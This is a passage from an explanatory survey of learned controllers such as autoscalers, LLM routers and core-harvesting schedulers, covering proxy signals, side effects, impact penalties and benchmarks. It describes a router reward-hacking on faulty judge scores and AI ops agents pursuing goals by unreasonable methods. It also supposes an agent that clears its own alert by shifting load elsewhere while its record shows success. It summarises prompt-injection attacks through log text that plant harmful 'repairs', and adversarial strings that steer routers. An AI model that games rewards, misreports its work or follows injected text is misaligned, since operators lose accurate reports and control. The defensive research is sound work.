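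Adding signals improves coverage, but each one creates another way to request capacity by mistake. GitHub's rule had too few signals. At Sentry, any of five signals could add copies, and at least one had a badly chosen target. Hochstein argues that every service behaves differently under load, so in practice only load tests can show whether a scaling policy is right. The teams that own the services are rarely experts in autoscaling.

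He also warns against explaining the outage by the faulty policy alone. Large systems usually keep working despite many hidden defects, so a defect causes an outage only in combination with other conditions. At GitHub these included the traffic peak, the retries and the limits of the load-balancing machines. Correcting the policy would remove one cause, though an autoscaler that covered the sidecar might have stopped the failure at the start.

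### Routers that learn from faulty scores

The goal of a router that chooses between AI models is a good answer at a low price. Price is easy to measure, but answer quality usually isn't, so engineers often ask another language model to grade the answers. RouteNLP, the router that improved over several rounds of retraining, learned partly from automated scores of this general kind.

In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) tested how far such grades can be trusted. They ran about 51,700 queries through four models of increasing ability from Google's Gemma 4 family and had a language model grade the answers. Two of the test sets were multiple-choice, so Garg and Sagtani could compare the grades with the correct letters.

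| Questions and measure | Smallest model | Largest model | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, correct letter | 53.2% | 82.1% | 28.9 points |
| General knowledge, language-model judge | 42.4% | 58.3% | 15.9 points |
| Medicine, correct letter | 42.9% | 83.3% | 40.4 points |
| Medicine, language-model judge | 38.1% | 88.8% | 50.7 points |

The judge undervalued the larger models on general knowledge and overvalued them on medicine, where it rewarded confident, well-organised prose even when the chosen answer was wrong. It ranked the four models correctly on both tests, but a router also needs a measure of how much better one model's answers are to decide whether they are worth the extra price.

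Suppose a correct answer is worth 5 cents and the largest model costs 1 cent more per query than the smallest. On the general knowledge questions, the true gain in accuracy is worth 28.9% × 5 = 1.4 cents, so the larger model is worth its extra cost. By the judge's figures, the gain is worth only 0.8 cents, so a router trained on them would send every query to the smallest model. Its reward would rise as the true value of its answers fell, which is reward hacking by the definition above.

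The letters are also an imperfect standard. Limits on answer length cut off 65% of the general knowledge answers and 57% of the medical ones, sometimes before the letter appeared. Garg and Sagtani excluded answers without a readable letter from the accuracy figures, which removed 12.4% of the smallest model's general knowledge answers but only 5.4% of the largest model's. The judge was also one of the four models tested.

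They then trained three routers to predict the cheapest model that would earn full marks, using 12,000 everyday instructions. The smallest model was the right label for 79.3% of them, and ordinary training produced routers that chose it every time. Replacing the input with random numbers, or shuffling the labels, gave the same result, so the routers had learned only which label was most common. A router like this is right 79.3% of the time by its own measure, yet it never routes anything. (The paper elsewhere applies the 79.3% to all queries that some model could solve, but its own counts give about 61%.)

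Garg and Sagtani estimate that faulty evaluation and collapsed routers reduce performance on knowledge questions by 13–17 percentage points. The two problems are less closely linked than this estimate implies. They trained the routers on instructions without an answer key, so they could not check how many of the training labels were wrong. Accurate labels with the same imbalance would probably have caused the same collapse. Their remedies address the problems separately, by checking the judge against known answers where these exist and by penalising serious mistakes more heavily during training.

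Labels can be misleading even when the grader is perfect. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, consider a query that a small model answers correctly 60% of the time and a mid-priced model 90% of the time, when the operator requires 85%. If engineers try each model once and record the cheapest one that succeeds, the label is "small" 60% of the time, although only the mid-priced model meets the requirement. Running each model several times to estimate its success rate avoids this, but costs more.

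Better labels may still leave routers far short of the ideal. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The five leading methods differed by an average of only 0.22 percentage points. The best router was 10.6 to 29.4 points below an ideal one that knew in advance which models would answer correctly. Part of that gap comes from luck in single answers, but about 93% of the gap remained on one benchmark when Lu and colleagues used the majority result of ten answers.

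The routers had mostly learned which models are good on average, not which one suits a particular query. Much of the shortfall came from hard queries that few models could answer. Training on more than ten times as much data, with larger text encoders and further tuning, improved eight of the methods by an average of only 1.24 points. Lu and colleagues suggest that the query may contain too little information, and that routers could do better if they were given the start of each model's answer. In terms of the first test, the text of a query predicts answer quality too weakly, however well a router learns to use it.

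Some simpler signals, such as message length, are worse. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that length is a poor indicator of a message's difficulty. "Is this contract valid?" is a short question that may need legal expertise, while extracting the email addresses from a long document is easy.

An average can conceal harm. Suppose a cheap model answers 99% of queries correctly, and the 1% it gets wrong are all the questions about how certain medicines interact. A router that sends every query to this model meets a target of 99% average quality but gives a wrong answer to every user who asks about those interactions. Setting a minimum quality for each group of queries prevents this, but only if someone has defined the group and measures quality within it.

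### Health costs as a proxy for need

The best-measured example of such a failure comes from American health care. Hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex medical needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The algorithm had learned to predict each patient's future health costs as a proxy for need. It allocated a limited resource, but it did not run in a loop of live measurements.

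The risk score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their score was above a threshold, and at that threshold Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

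The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients above that score from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also used the same data to train models on different targets, and Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. Working with the algorithm's developer, they found that a target combining health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

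An audit of the algorithm's accuracy would have missed this, because the algorithm predicted costs accurately. Researchers found the bias only when they compared its scores with a separate measure of health. Operators of learned routers or autoscalers can do a similar check by comparing the signal with a slower, more expensive measurement of the goal on a sample of cases, separately for different groups of users.

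### Signals that other people can write

The proxies described so far misled controllers by accident. But outsiders who can influence a controller's measurements also have some control over its decisions.

Judoscale's *Post-mortem* describes how one customer accidentally disrupted a service that runs autoscaling for other businesses. The customer sent measurements dated far in the future, apparently from a laptop. The system treated that date as the latest for every customer, found no measurements from the others at that date, and so did not add capacity for them for 12 hours. It could still remove capacity, because that part of the algorithm worked differently. Either rejecting impossible dates or keeping customers' data separate would have prevented the failure.

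An attacker can make an autoscaler repeatedly add and remove machines by sending traffic in bursts. Bremler-Barr, Brosh and Sides described this "Yo-Yo" attack in *DDoS Attack on Cloud Auto-scaling Mechanisms* (2017). The victim pays for the extra machines after each burst has ended, and its users get slow responses while new machines start. In *Kubernetes Autoscaling: YoYo Attack Vulnerability and Mitigation* (2021), Ben David and Bremler-Barr found that services on Kubernetes were also vulnerable. New copies of a service start quickly, but the cluster may also need new virtual machines, which take longer.

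The traffic in a Yo-Yo attack is real, so checking that the readings are accurate doesn't help. Ben David and Bremler-Barr trained a classifier that could recognise the attack from its effects on the cluster. Removing copies more slowly, the usual protection against swings, would reduce restarts but make the victim pay for longer.

Controllers that contain a language model have a further weakness because they read text as well as numbers. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2025), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues studied AI agents that diagnose and repair computer systems. These agents read logs, which often include text from users' requests. The researchers showed that an outsider with no access to the agent could use such requests to plant a false explanation for a fault, along with a harmful "repair" that the agent might then carry out. Their defence removes untrusted text from the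 logs before the agent reads them. In their tests it blocked these attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work, which is plausible because agents seldom need users' own words to diagnose a fault.

A router cannot discard the user's text, because it uses that text as its signal for choosing a model. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) showed that adding certain strings of words to almost any query causes a router to send it to the more expensive model. The strings worked against several open-source and commercial routers, including some whose inner workings the researchers could not see, and they did not make the answers worse. Filtering out unnatural text was not a reliable defence, because the researchers could also produce strings natural enough to pass the filter. Limiting how much each user can spend on the expensive model doesn't depend on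 recognising the strings, but it also restricts users who ask many hard questions.

Operators can face the same problem inside their own systems, because many routers rely on servers to report their own load. Prequal's designers use this deliberately in part of YouTube, where a server that already holds the data for a request can, for example, report a tenth of its real load to attract the request. A compromised server could presumably attract traffic the same way. A router that counts its own unanswered requests to each server has at least one figure that the server can't simply invent, but that count doesn't protect it from a server that answers quickly with errors.

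## Effects that no metric records

A controller can receive accurate signals, optimize a sensible objective and still harm people whom that objective leaves out. Such harm is a side effect, meaning an effect of the controller's actions that neither its objective nor its monitors record. Unlike a bad proxy signal, which makes the controller fail at its own objective, a side effect can occur even when the controller fully achieves that objective.

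Suppose a controller minimises the cost of servers plus the delay to its own jobs. The total it should minimise has a third term:

full total = cost + a × (delay to its own jobs) + b × (delay to others)

The weights a and b convert delay into money. Leaving out the last term is the same as setting b to zero, so the controller picks a harmful option whenever that option is even slightly cheaper.

### Lending out idle cores

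Suppose a tenant (a customer who shares a machine with others) rents eight processor cores, each of which can work on a separate task. It normally uses four, but once a second it needs all eight for 50 milliseconds. Its average use is 4.2 cores, so almost half of its capacity looks spare.

A controller needs four cores for delay-tolerant batch work, such as overnight data analysis. It can rent four more cores or borrow four idle ones from the tenant's eight. If it borrows them, it takes 10 milliseconds to return them when a burst begins, and the tenant falls behind by 4 × 10 = 40 core-milliseconds of work. New requests then keep all eight cores busy, so the backlog lasts until the burst ends, and most requests in the burst wait an extra 40/8 = 5 milliseconds. If the service normally answers in half a millisecond, nearly one request in ten takes up to eleven times as long.

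The table compares the two options in cents per hour. The prices are illustrative, and each millisecond of the tenant's extra wait counts as 1 cent.

| | Rent four cores | Borrow four cores |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the cores | 4 | 0 |
| Delay to the batch work | 0 | 1 |
| **Total the controller records** | **4** | **1** |
| Delay to the tenant | 0 | 5 |
| **Full total** | **4** | **6** |

Borrowing looks less harmful than the alternative but does more harm overall. The tenant's average CPU use does not show the harm either, because the tenant completes the same work, only later.

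### Harm to neighbours on the same machine

*SmartHarvest* (Wang, Arya and colleagues, 2021) describes a learned controller that lends out customers' idle cores in this way. A cloud company usually cannot see how fast a customer's programs respond, so the controller relies on CPU use. It predicts the peak number of cores customers will need in the next fraction of a second, keeps some idle cores in reserve, and lends the rest to batch work.

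The controller's training penalises predicting too few cores more heavily than predicting too many. This in effect restores the missing term to the objective, measured in cores instead of delay. Returning a core took around 10 milliseconds with the standard software, and Wang and colleagues also built a faster version. In all their experiments, customers' P99 latency rose by no more than 10%.

Ordinary hand-written controls can do much worse. In *Harvesting Spare CPU Resources in Container Systems*, Hall, Sarma and colleagues ran a database that used four cores on average and eight at its peak beside a batch program that used every core it could get. When Linux gave the batch program a low priority, the database's P99 latency was 250% higher than when it ran alone. When the batch program was instead capped at six cores' worth of time, latency was 225% higher, and combining the low priority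 with a cap of four cores' worth reduced the increase to 19%. These controls divide processor time, not whole cores, and take milliseconds to act. A hand-written rule that kept a varying reserve of idle cores limited the increase to 4% while lending out up to 75% of the unused cores.

Hall and colleagues also found that network interrupts, which make a core stop its current task to handle incoming data, raised the P99 latency of three latency-sensitive programs by 21–33% when they occurred on those programs' cores. The operating system's scheduler does not track this harm, so a controller that uses only the scheduler's figures could cause the slowdown without detecting it.

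Moving cores faster reduces the harm but does not remove it. *Grouper* (2026) examines Caladan, a research scheduler that uses hand-written rules and reclaims a core after its owner has had no work for 2 microseconds. To give the owner a core again, Caladan must detect the waiting work, choose a core, interrupt the batch task there, wait for it to stop, and wake the owner's program. It runs its full check for waiting work only every 10 microseconds. A service that pauses for a few tens of microseconds between requests can therefore incur this delay repeatedly. Production systems take far longer than a few tens of microseconds to react, according to *Offering Microsecond-Scale Cross-VM Core Elasticity on Colocated Lightweight Virtual Machines* (2026).

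### Worse answers from the wrong server or model

A router that balances load can make answers worse by sending requests to unsuitable servers. Those requests still get prompt answers and count as served.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that in August 2025 some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. From 5 August the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent more short requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

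Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, a month after the fault began, and finished rolling it out on its own platform by 16 September. Customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google were much less affected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

Routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the overall rate understated the harm to some users. For example, if 0.8% of messages are misrouted across 1,000 conversations of 50 messages each, that is 400 messages. If they are spread at random, about 330 conversations contain at least one. If every misrouted conversation stays on the wrong server throughout, only eight conversations are affected, but every message in them is misrouted. A monitor that tracks the average would show 0.8% in both cases.

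Anthropic gives several reasons why its checks missed the problem. Its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Two bugs unrelated to routing were also making answers worse, so the reports were contradictory. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with an apparently ordinary load-balancing change. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

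The postmortem attributes the fault to the router's logic and does not mention any learning in it. It also states that Anthropic never lowers quality because of demand or server load, so the harm was an accident of how requests were distributed, not a deliberate attempt to save resources.

OpenAI's GPT-5 router, by contrast, was learned. It chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed and any explicit request to think hard. The *GPT-5 system card* says OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred, and measured correctness.

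On 8 August 2025, the day after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been out of service "for a chunk of the day", which made the model seem "way dumber" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Altman did not say how many users the failure affected, exactly how long it lasted or why checks had not prevented it. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users also complained about the router itself, because one product name covered several models, some weaker and cheaper.

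This case fits the definition of a side effect less well. Answer quality was part of the router's training, and the problem Altman described came from an outage, not from a choice the router had learned to make. The case does show how hard it is for users to tell which model is answering when a router chooses for them. Altman promised to show this more clearly, to make the reasoning model easier to select by hand, and to change how the router decided between models. The last promise suggests that the outage was not the only problem.

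### Controllers that work alone but not together

Several controllers can also harm one another, even if each works well alone. Qiu (2024), in *Cloud Systems Management with Efficient and Robust Online Learning*, a dissertation at the University of Illinois, tested this on a serverless platform, where customers upload small programs called functions and the provider decides what resources each one gets. A separate learned controller, or agent, managed each function. It set the function's share of CPU time, its memory limit and its number of copies, and received this reward:

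0.3 × (SLO score) + 0.35 × (CPU use + memory use)

The SLO score is 1 if the function meets its latency objective and falls as latency rises above it. The reward for a function that meets its objective and uses 60% of its CPU and memory allocation is 0.3 + 0.35 × 1.2 = 0.72. The agent loses a point for impossible actions and for rapid reversals, but the reward includes nothing about other functions.

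An agent trained and run with no other functions present had P99 latency at least 1.6 times better than that of ENSURE, a hand-written autoscaler, at similar CPU use. Qiu then ran twelve such agents together, and P99 latency rose to between 2.2 and 4.8 times its level when each ran alone.

One cause was that CPU shares are relative. If two functions hold 512 shares each, each gets half of the processor when both are busy. If the first function's agent adds 256 shares, that function should get 768/1,280, or 60%. But if the second function's agent adds 512 at the same moment, the first function gets only 768/1,792, or 43%, less than it had before. In an experiment with this kind of clash, Qiu measured P99 latency up to 14 times worse than with one agent. In another case, an agent started a copy of a function on a new server because the current server was short of memory, just as a second agent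 was about to free enough.

Training the agents together did not solve the problem by itself. Each agent was learning while the others kept changing their behaviour, so what it had learned soon went out of date. For the one function whose results Qiu gives in detail, the reward was 55.9% lower than when its agent trained alone. He then tried three remedies:

| Method | Did training converge? | P99 latency compared with one agent alone |
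|---|---|---|
| Train separately, then run together | Yes, separately | 2.2 to 4.8 times as high |
| Train together on the average reward of all agents | No | About as bad as the row above |
| Train together and act one at a time | Yes | 22–68% higher |
| Train together on the average reward, with a summary of the other agents (SIMPPO) | Yes | Up to 9% higher |

Unlike the original objective, the average reward gives each agent an incentive to avoid harming the others. It still failed when the agents had no information about what the others were doing. Including the harm in the objective is therefore not always enough, because the controller must also be able to learn which of its actions cause that harm.

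Having the agents take turns fixed the training, but each turn took about a second, and with more than ten agents some had to wait too long. SIMPPO lets the agents act at the same time. During training, it gives each agent the totals of the other agents' allocations and recent changes, along with their average SLO score and resource use.

Poor coordination probably caused most of the slowdowns, rather than more functions competing for the same machines. SIMPPO kept latency within about 9% of the single-agent level with 27 functions running, more than twice as many as in the original test. ENSURE, which does not learn, slowed by 27–33% under the same conditions. The experiments ran on a small cluster where one operator controlled every agent, and separate companies might not share the information that SIMPPO needs. When Qiu added five functions, the average reward fell by 16.6% and took about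 1.2 hours of training to recover, so a platform whose functions change every few minutes might never settle.

### Penalising departures from a baseline

Adding a term for each harm works only for harms that designers have thought of. Research on AI safety has proposed a more general remedy, an impact penalty, which discourages a controller from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the controller receives:

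reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

The baseline is the state used for comparison, d measures the distance from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The paper compares several baselines and distance measures, and the idle-core example shows how much these choices matter.

One baseline for penalising changes is the state when the controller started. If the tenant's business later grows and the tenant uses more cores, the controller is penalised for a change it did not cause, and it could reduce the penalty by denying the tenant the extra cores. In one simulated world, this baseline led an agent to take sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner could eat it.

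Another baseline is what would have happened if the controller had never acted. Suppose the controller earns a one-time reward for giving more cores to an overloaded service. In the baseline, the service is still overloaded, so the penalty for differing from the baseline continues until the controller takes the cores back.

A third option, stepwise inaction, compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. This avoids both problems, but it finds no harm when the controller lends an idle core, because the tenant has not yet lost anything. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project both situations forward, assuming that the controller takes no further action. This projection leaves out the return of the cores, which limits the harm. Once a burst arrives, keeping the cores on loan counts as doing nothing and adds no new penalty, so the forecast made at the time of the loan has to capture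 all of the harm. That requires predicting the tenant's bursts, as SmartHarvest does.

The researchers also compare two main measures of distance. Relative reachability is the average loss of access to other states:

average over states s of max(R(baseline → s) − R(current → s), 0)

Here R is a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the controller can get from one state to another. Attainable utility instead considers a set of possible goals, g, and the best score, V, that the controller could still achieve on each:

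average over goals g of |V_g(baseline) − V_g(current)|

Both measures focus on lost options. In small grid-based simulations, both avoided the bad incentives above when combined with stepwise inaction. They also penalised a large irreversible change more than a small one, unlike a simpler measure that checks only whether the controller can return to the baseline.

Lending a core, however, is easy to reverse. If the state records only how the cores are assigned, a loan rules out almost no future states, because the controller can return the cores within 10 milliseconds. If the state also records when every request finished, a late answer is irreversible, but so is almost any change of allocation, because it alters some finishing times. The penalty would then discourage useful changes along with harmful ones.

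A simpler version could count how many cores each party can use immediately. Borrowing four cores takes four from the tenant and gives four to the batch work, an average change of 4. If the penalty counts only losses, the average is 2. With β = 3, the penalty is 6 cents an hour, and the controller rents cores even at night, when the tenant has no bursts and borrowing would harm nobody. With β = 1, the penalty is 2 cents, and the controller borrows during the day, when renting is better by the full total. The measure is the same day and night because it counts the cores the tenant could use, whether or not it needs them.

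For known neighbours on a machine, estimating their delay directly is likely to work better than a general impact penalty. An impact penalty is most useful for harms that nobody has listed, but the evidence for it here comes from small simulated worlds whose designers could list the possible states. A data centre with many controllers is also harder to model, because predicting what happens if one controller does nothing requires predicting how all the others will respond.

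### Whether AI agents should run operations

Some engineers now propose giving AI agents much wider control. Boris Tane, who founded a company based on the idea, argues that agents can already do most on-call work, which means responding to faults at any hour. The agents would investigate alerts, fix what they could, and call a person only for a new kind of problem, after gathering the evidence.

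Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, points out that AI agents that do operations work are control systems, because they take actions to keep a system healthy. He accepts that they will fix many problems. A controller needs some complexity to handle a wide range of situations, and AI agents have more of it than conventional automation. But that complexity also makes their behaviour hard to foresee. He cites recent security incidents at OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, in which agents pursued their goals by methods people would have considered unreasonable. He expects more capable models to be even harder to predict.

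Hochstein's main concern is that agents will keep trying to fix a fault they cannot fix, and make it worse. The people who step in will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have changed, perhaps while the agents are still acting. He predicts this but does not describe an outage in which it has happened. Conventional automation has caused similar trouble, though. During the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers had to switch off an automatic failover that kept removing working machines.

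The same outage also supports Tane's case. After the database recovered, AWS's engineers took almost two hours to find a way to relieve the overloaded management system. An agent that found it sooner would have spared customers much of the disruption.

Hochstein and Tane disagree mainly about whether an agent will recognise when a problem is beyond it. Tane's plan depends on the agent calling for help before it does damage. Success on routine faults is weak evidence that it will, because those faults rarely require the agent to stop. Qiu's results are another reason for caution. His agents had each performed well alone, and an operations agent would share its system with autoscalers, routers and perhaps other agents. The agent could clear its own alert by shifting load to a service it does not monitor, and its record would show a successful repair.

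## Whether learned controllers fail more than hand-tuned ones

Researchers have published learned controllers for more than a decade, but most production systems still run hand-tuned rules. The usual explanation is that learned controllers break down in real conditions, where measurements arrive late, workloads change and other programs on the same machines interfere. Few studies had exposed learned controllers to such conditions, so Khilji and colleagues tested the explanation.

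Late measurements also harm hand-written rules, so a learned controller that gets worse under lag supports the explanation only if it gets worse by more than the rule it would replace. Whether it does depends heavily on the rule chosen for comparison.

### Nine predictions

Khilji and colleagues chose three influential systems trained by reinforcement learning. DeepRM decides which waiting jobs a cluster should start. Decima schedules data-processing jobs whose tasks depend on one another. The third is an autoscaler that Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini published in 2019. Khilji and colleagues compared each system with the strongest hand-written rule in its released code, under three disturbances:

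- **Lag.** Both controllers received old readings, ten seconds late in the case of the autoscaler.
- **Heavier tail.** A few jobs or requests took far longer than the rest.
- **Altered readings.** Small changes, calculated to push the learned controller towards a different decision, distorted its readings, while the hand-written rule received the true ones.

Before running any test with a disturbance, they registered nine predictions, one for each pairing of system and disturbance. Each predicted that the learned controller would do worse than the rule. They then ran each comparison 30 times, giving both controllers the same workload each time. The table shows the learned controller's average lead over the rule, in different units for each of the three systems. A negative number means the rule did better.

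| System and measure | Undisturbed | Lag | Heavier tail | Altered readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM, job slowdown | +24.5 | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Rossi's autoscaler, cost | −85.8 | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
| Decima, job completion time | 3.0% faster | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |

Seven of the nine predictions failed. The two that held both concern Rossi's autoscaler, which was already losing to the rule before any disturbance.

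Khilji and colleagues do not conclude that learned controllers are robust. The predictions they tested concerned which controller was ahead under a disturbance, not which one had lost more performance. For example, DeepRM's lead slipped from 24.5 to 23.6 when its readings were altered. That change is within the margin of error, but even a real loss of this size would have counted as a failed prediction, because DeepRM stayed ahead. The study also left out interference from other programs, so it did not test that part of the usual explanation.

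### One autoscaler against two rules

Rossi's autoscaler had the largest reversal in the table, going from 86 cost units behind the plain threshold controller described earlier to 965 ahead once readings arrived late. The autoscaler's own cost without any disturbance was about 204 units. It took the lead because the threshold controller swings between its limits when its readings are this late.

Khilji and colleagues repeated the test with a rule built to the Kubernetes specification and left everything else the same.

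| Condition | Learned controller's lead over the plain threshold | Lead over the Kubernetes-style rule |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Ten-second lag | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Heavier tail | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Altered readings | −91.0 | −36.8 |

The learned controller's lead under lag shrank from 965 to 23 units, and the Kubernetes-style rule was cheaper in the other three conditions. These results depend somewhat on the rule's settings. Khilji and colleagues tried eight combinations, with CPU targets from 40% to 70%. The learned controller's lead under lag never exceeded 62 units, and at targets of 60% or more, the rule was cheaper even with the lag.

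The plain threshold is a weak baseline only under lag. In the other three conditions, it cost about 54 units less than the Kubernetes-style rule, which is more cautious. Under lag, that caution saved 942 units. Based on these two differences alone, the cautious rule would have the lower average cost if readings were ten seconds late more than about 5% of the time.

The learned controller also changed the configuration far more often than the threshold rule, making roughly 1,500 changes per test window in undisturbed runs, compared with 56. The cost measure barely reflects this difference because it gives configuration changes a weight of only 0.01, compared with 0.90 for meeting the service target and 0.09 for resources. When Khilji and colleagues raised the weight on changes to 0.30, the threshold rule's lead in those runs grew from 99 to 487 units. No choice of weight changed which controller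 won, but the difference would matter to an operator whose service suffers from constant restarts.

### Decima and DeepRM

The paper that introduced Decima reported a 21% improvement over tuned hand-written rules on a cluster of 25 machines. Its released code contains a simulator with two simpler rules, so nobody can use it to repeat the published comparison. Khilji and colleagues trained Decima for the full period specified in the code and found that it did 3.0% better than a rule that divides the machines among jobs in fixed shares. The two results can both be correct because the rules and test environments differed, but outsiders can check only the 3.0% figure.

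A learned controller can keep its lead even when compared with a stronger rule. Khilji and colleagues wrote a scheduler that always picks the job with the least work remaining, and Decima beat it in all four conditions.

The size of the lag mattered more. At the main lag setting, Decima beat the fixed-share rule in all 30 runs, by 24% to 40%. At a quarter of that lag, the rule won 24 of the 30 runs. A study that tested only one of these lags could have found seemingly clear support for either controller. Decima's average lead on the heavier-tailed workload was also fragile, because it won only 16 of the 30 runs and a few extreme cases produced most of that lead.

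Much of DeepRM's lead under lag came from how the test handled outdated decisions. When the hand-written rule's delayed decision was no longer possible, the simulator did nothing, which happened in 68.6% of steps. When the simulator instead started the first job that fitted, DeepRM's lead fell by about 63%, to roughly 72. This was still well above its undisturbed lead of 24.5.

The altered readings changed DeepRM's preferred action in 69.8% of cases, but its overall performance hardly changed. Perhaps many of its options are about equally good, so a wrong choice does little harm. Khilji and colleagues tested this by retraining DeepRM with fewer jobs to choose from. The altered readings did no detectable extra harm when it had three options instead of ten, and with a single option it failed to learn the task. These results don't support the explanation, and the cause remains unknown. The attack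 was designed to change individual decisions. An attack that targeted the most harmful mistakes might do more damage, but the study did not test this.

### Why comparison rules are often weak

A learned controller can look good because it was compared with a badly chosen baseline. Rossi and colleagues originally compared their autoscaler with fixed allocations and other learned versions. Their simulator included the plain threshold rule, but they did not report a comparison with it. The rule later turned out to be cheaper in undisturbed conditions. Khilji and colleagues point to a similar pattern in research on recommender systems, where most published neural methods performed worse than properly tuned older methods.

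They blame publication incentives, which reward researchers for beating a convenient rule and give them little reason to build a strong one. This is plausible, but their experiments show only that the comparisons are weak, not why researchers choose them.

The hand-tuned controller in a comparison may also use a worse signal than the learned one. *VERA* cites a learned autoscaler for AI models on graphics processors (GPUs) that reduced P95 latency by a factor of up to 6.7 compared with rules based only on CPU use. A GPU can be overloaded while the CPU is nearly idle, so much of that gain may come from the better signal. Comparing the autoscaler with a hand-written rule based on GPU use would show how much of the gain comes from learning.

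### A calibrated rule against six algorithms

*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes a more careful comparison. Its benchmark, RLScale-Bench, tests six reinforcement-learning algorithms against the Kubernetes formula with a CPU target of 70%. The benchmark simulates one service with one to ten copies, using formulas set from measurements on a small real cluster.

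Zhang and colleagues trained each algorithm for 50,000 steps of 15 seconds, almost nine days of simulated time, on traffic that drifted at random. They trained five versions of each and tested them for a simulated hour on six kinds of traffic. The table shows results for the two strongest algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), on four of these kinds. A violation means the service was too slow or returned too many errors.

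| Traffic | Rule: violations | PPO: violations | PPO: extra cost | SAC: violations | SAC: extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 41% | 0 | 64% |
| Random drift, as in training | 10.8 | 12.6 | 13% | 1.9 | 28% |
| Frequent bursts | 30.0 | 13.7 | 24% | 8.1 | 48% |
| One sudden tripling | 15.0 | 19.1 | 43% | 18.9 | 86% |

Zhang and colleagues report that the rule cost the least on all six kinds of traffic. That ranking excludes an algorithm that always settled on a single copy and cost about half as much, because it had hundreds of violations on most kinds of traffic. On constant traffic, however, that algorithm averaged only 0.9 violations, so the rule was wasteful there.

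Learning helped most with bursts, where PPO reduced violations by 54%. Four of the six algorithms had fewer violations than the rule on this traffic even though they had not trained on it, which is evidence against the claim that a learned controller necessarily does worse than a hand-tuned one when the workload changes. On sudden spikes, the rule did slightly better, but results varied so much between training runs that the difference means little. The abstract nevertheless claims a similar advantage for learning on spikes.

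The learned controllers may have succeeded on bursts simply because they kept more copies running, although Zhang and colleagues credit learned anticipation. The benchmark tried only one CPU target for the rule, 70%. Lowering it to about 56% would have raised the rule's cost by roughly 24%, which is how much more PPO cost. Without a comparison at equal cost, it is unclear whether PPO used the extra capacity better than a rule with a lower target would have.

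The absolute violation counts may also be unreliable. The paper defines a violation as one 15-second step in which the service misses its limits, and an hour has 240 such steps, but some of the reported counts approach 1,000. Comparisons between controllers are probably more reliable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might have helped.

The Kubernetes rule also did better in a small test on real machines. Wang, Alam and Ullah (2026), in *ScaleBench*, ran a demonstration shop with ten services on two virtual machines, under traffic modelled on Wikipedia's. Under the Kubernetes rule, 1.0% of requests exceeded the limit of 500 milliseconds with a CPU target of 50%, and 4.7% did with a target of 80%. Under PBScaler, a partly learned autoscaler, 29.5% of requests exceeded the limit.

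PBScaler waits for a violation, identifies the services likely to be responsible, and searches for a better number of copies using a learned predictor. In the test, it ran many copies but latency kept spiking, which suggests that it was adding them in the wrong places. The test does not isolate the role of learning, because waiting for a violation could also explain the result. The test covered only one application and one 36-minute traffic pattern.

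### Evidence from live systems

The best controlled comparison on real users comes from video streaming. A streaming controller repeatedly decides how strongly to compress the next few seconds of video, based on signals such as how much video the viewer's device has stored. In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned viewers of a public website to different controllers without telling them which one they had. The main analysis covered about 459,000 streams.

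| Controller | Time stalled | Picture quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule based on stored video | 0.19% | 16.8 dB |
| Pensieve, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation | 0.17% | 16.5 dB |
| Fugu, a learned forecast with a conventional planner | 0.12% | 16.9 dB |

Pensieve stalled slightly less than the simple rule but delivered a worse picture, so Yan and colleagues found no overall advantage. The comparison was a little unfair to Pensieve, because its training rewarded the amount of data delivered instead of picture quality. Fugu did better on both measures. It learned from the live service's data, but only to predict how long each piece of video would take to send. A conventional planning method then made the decision.

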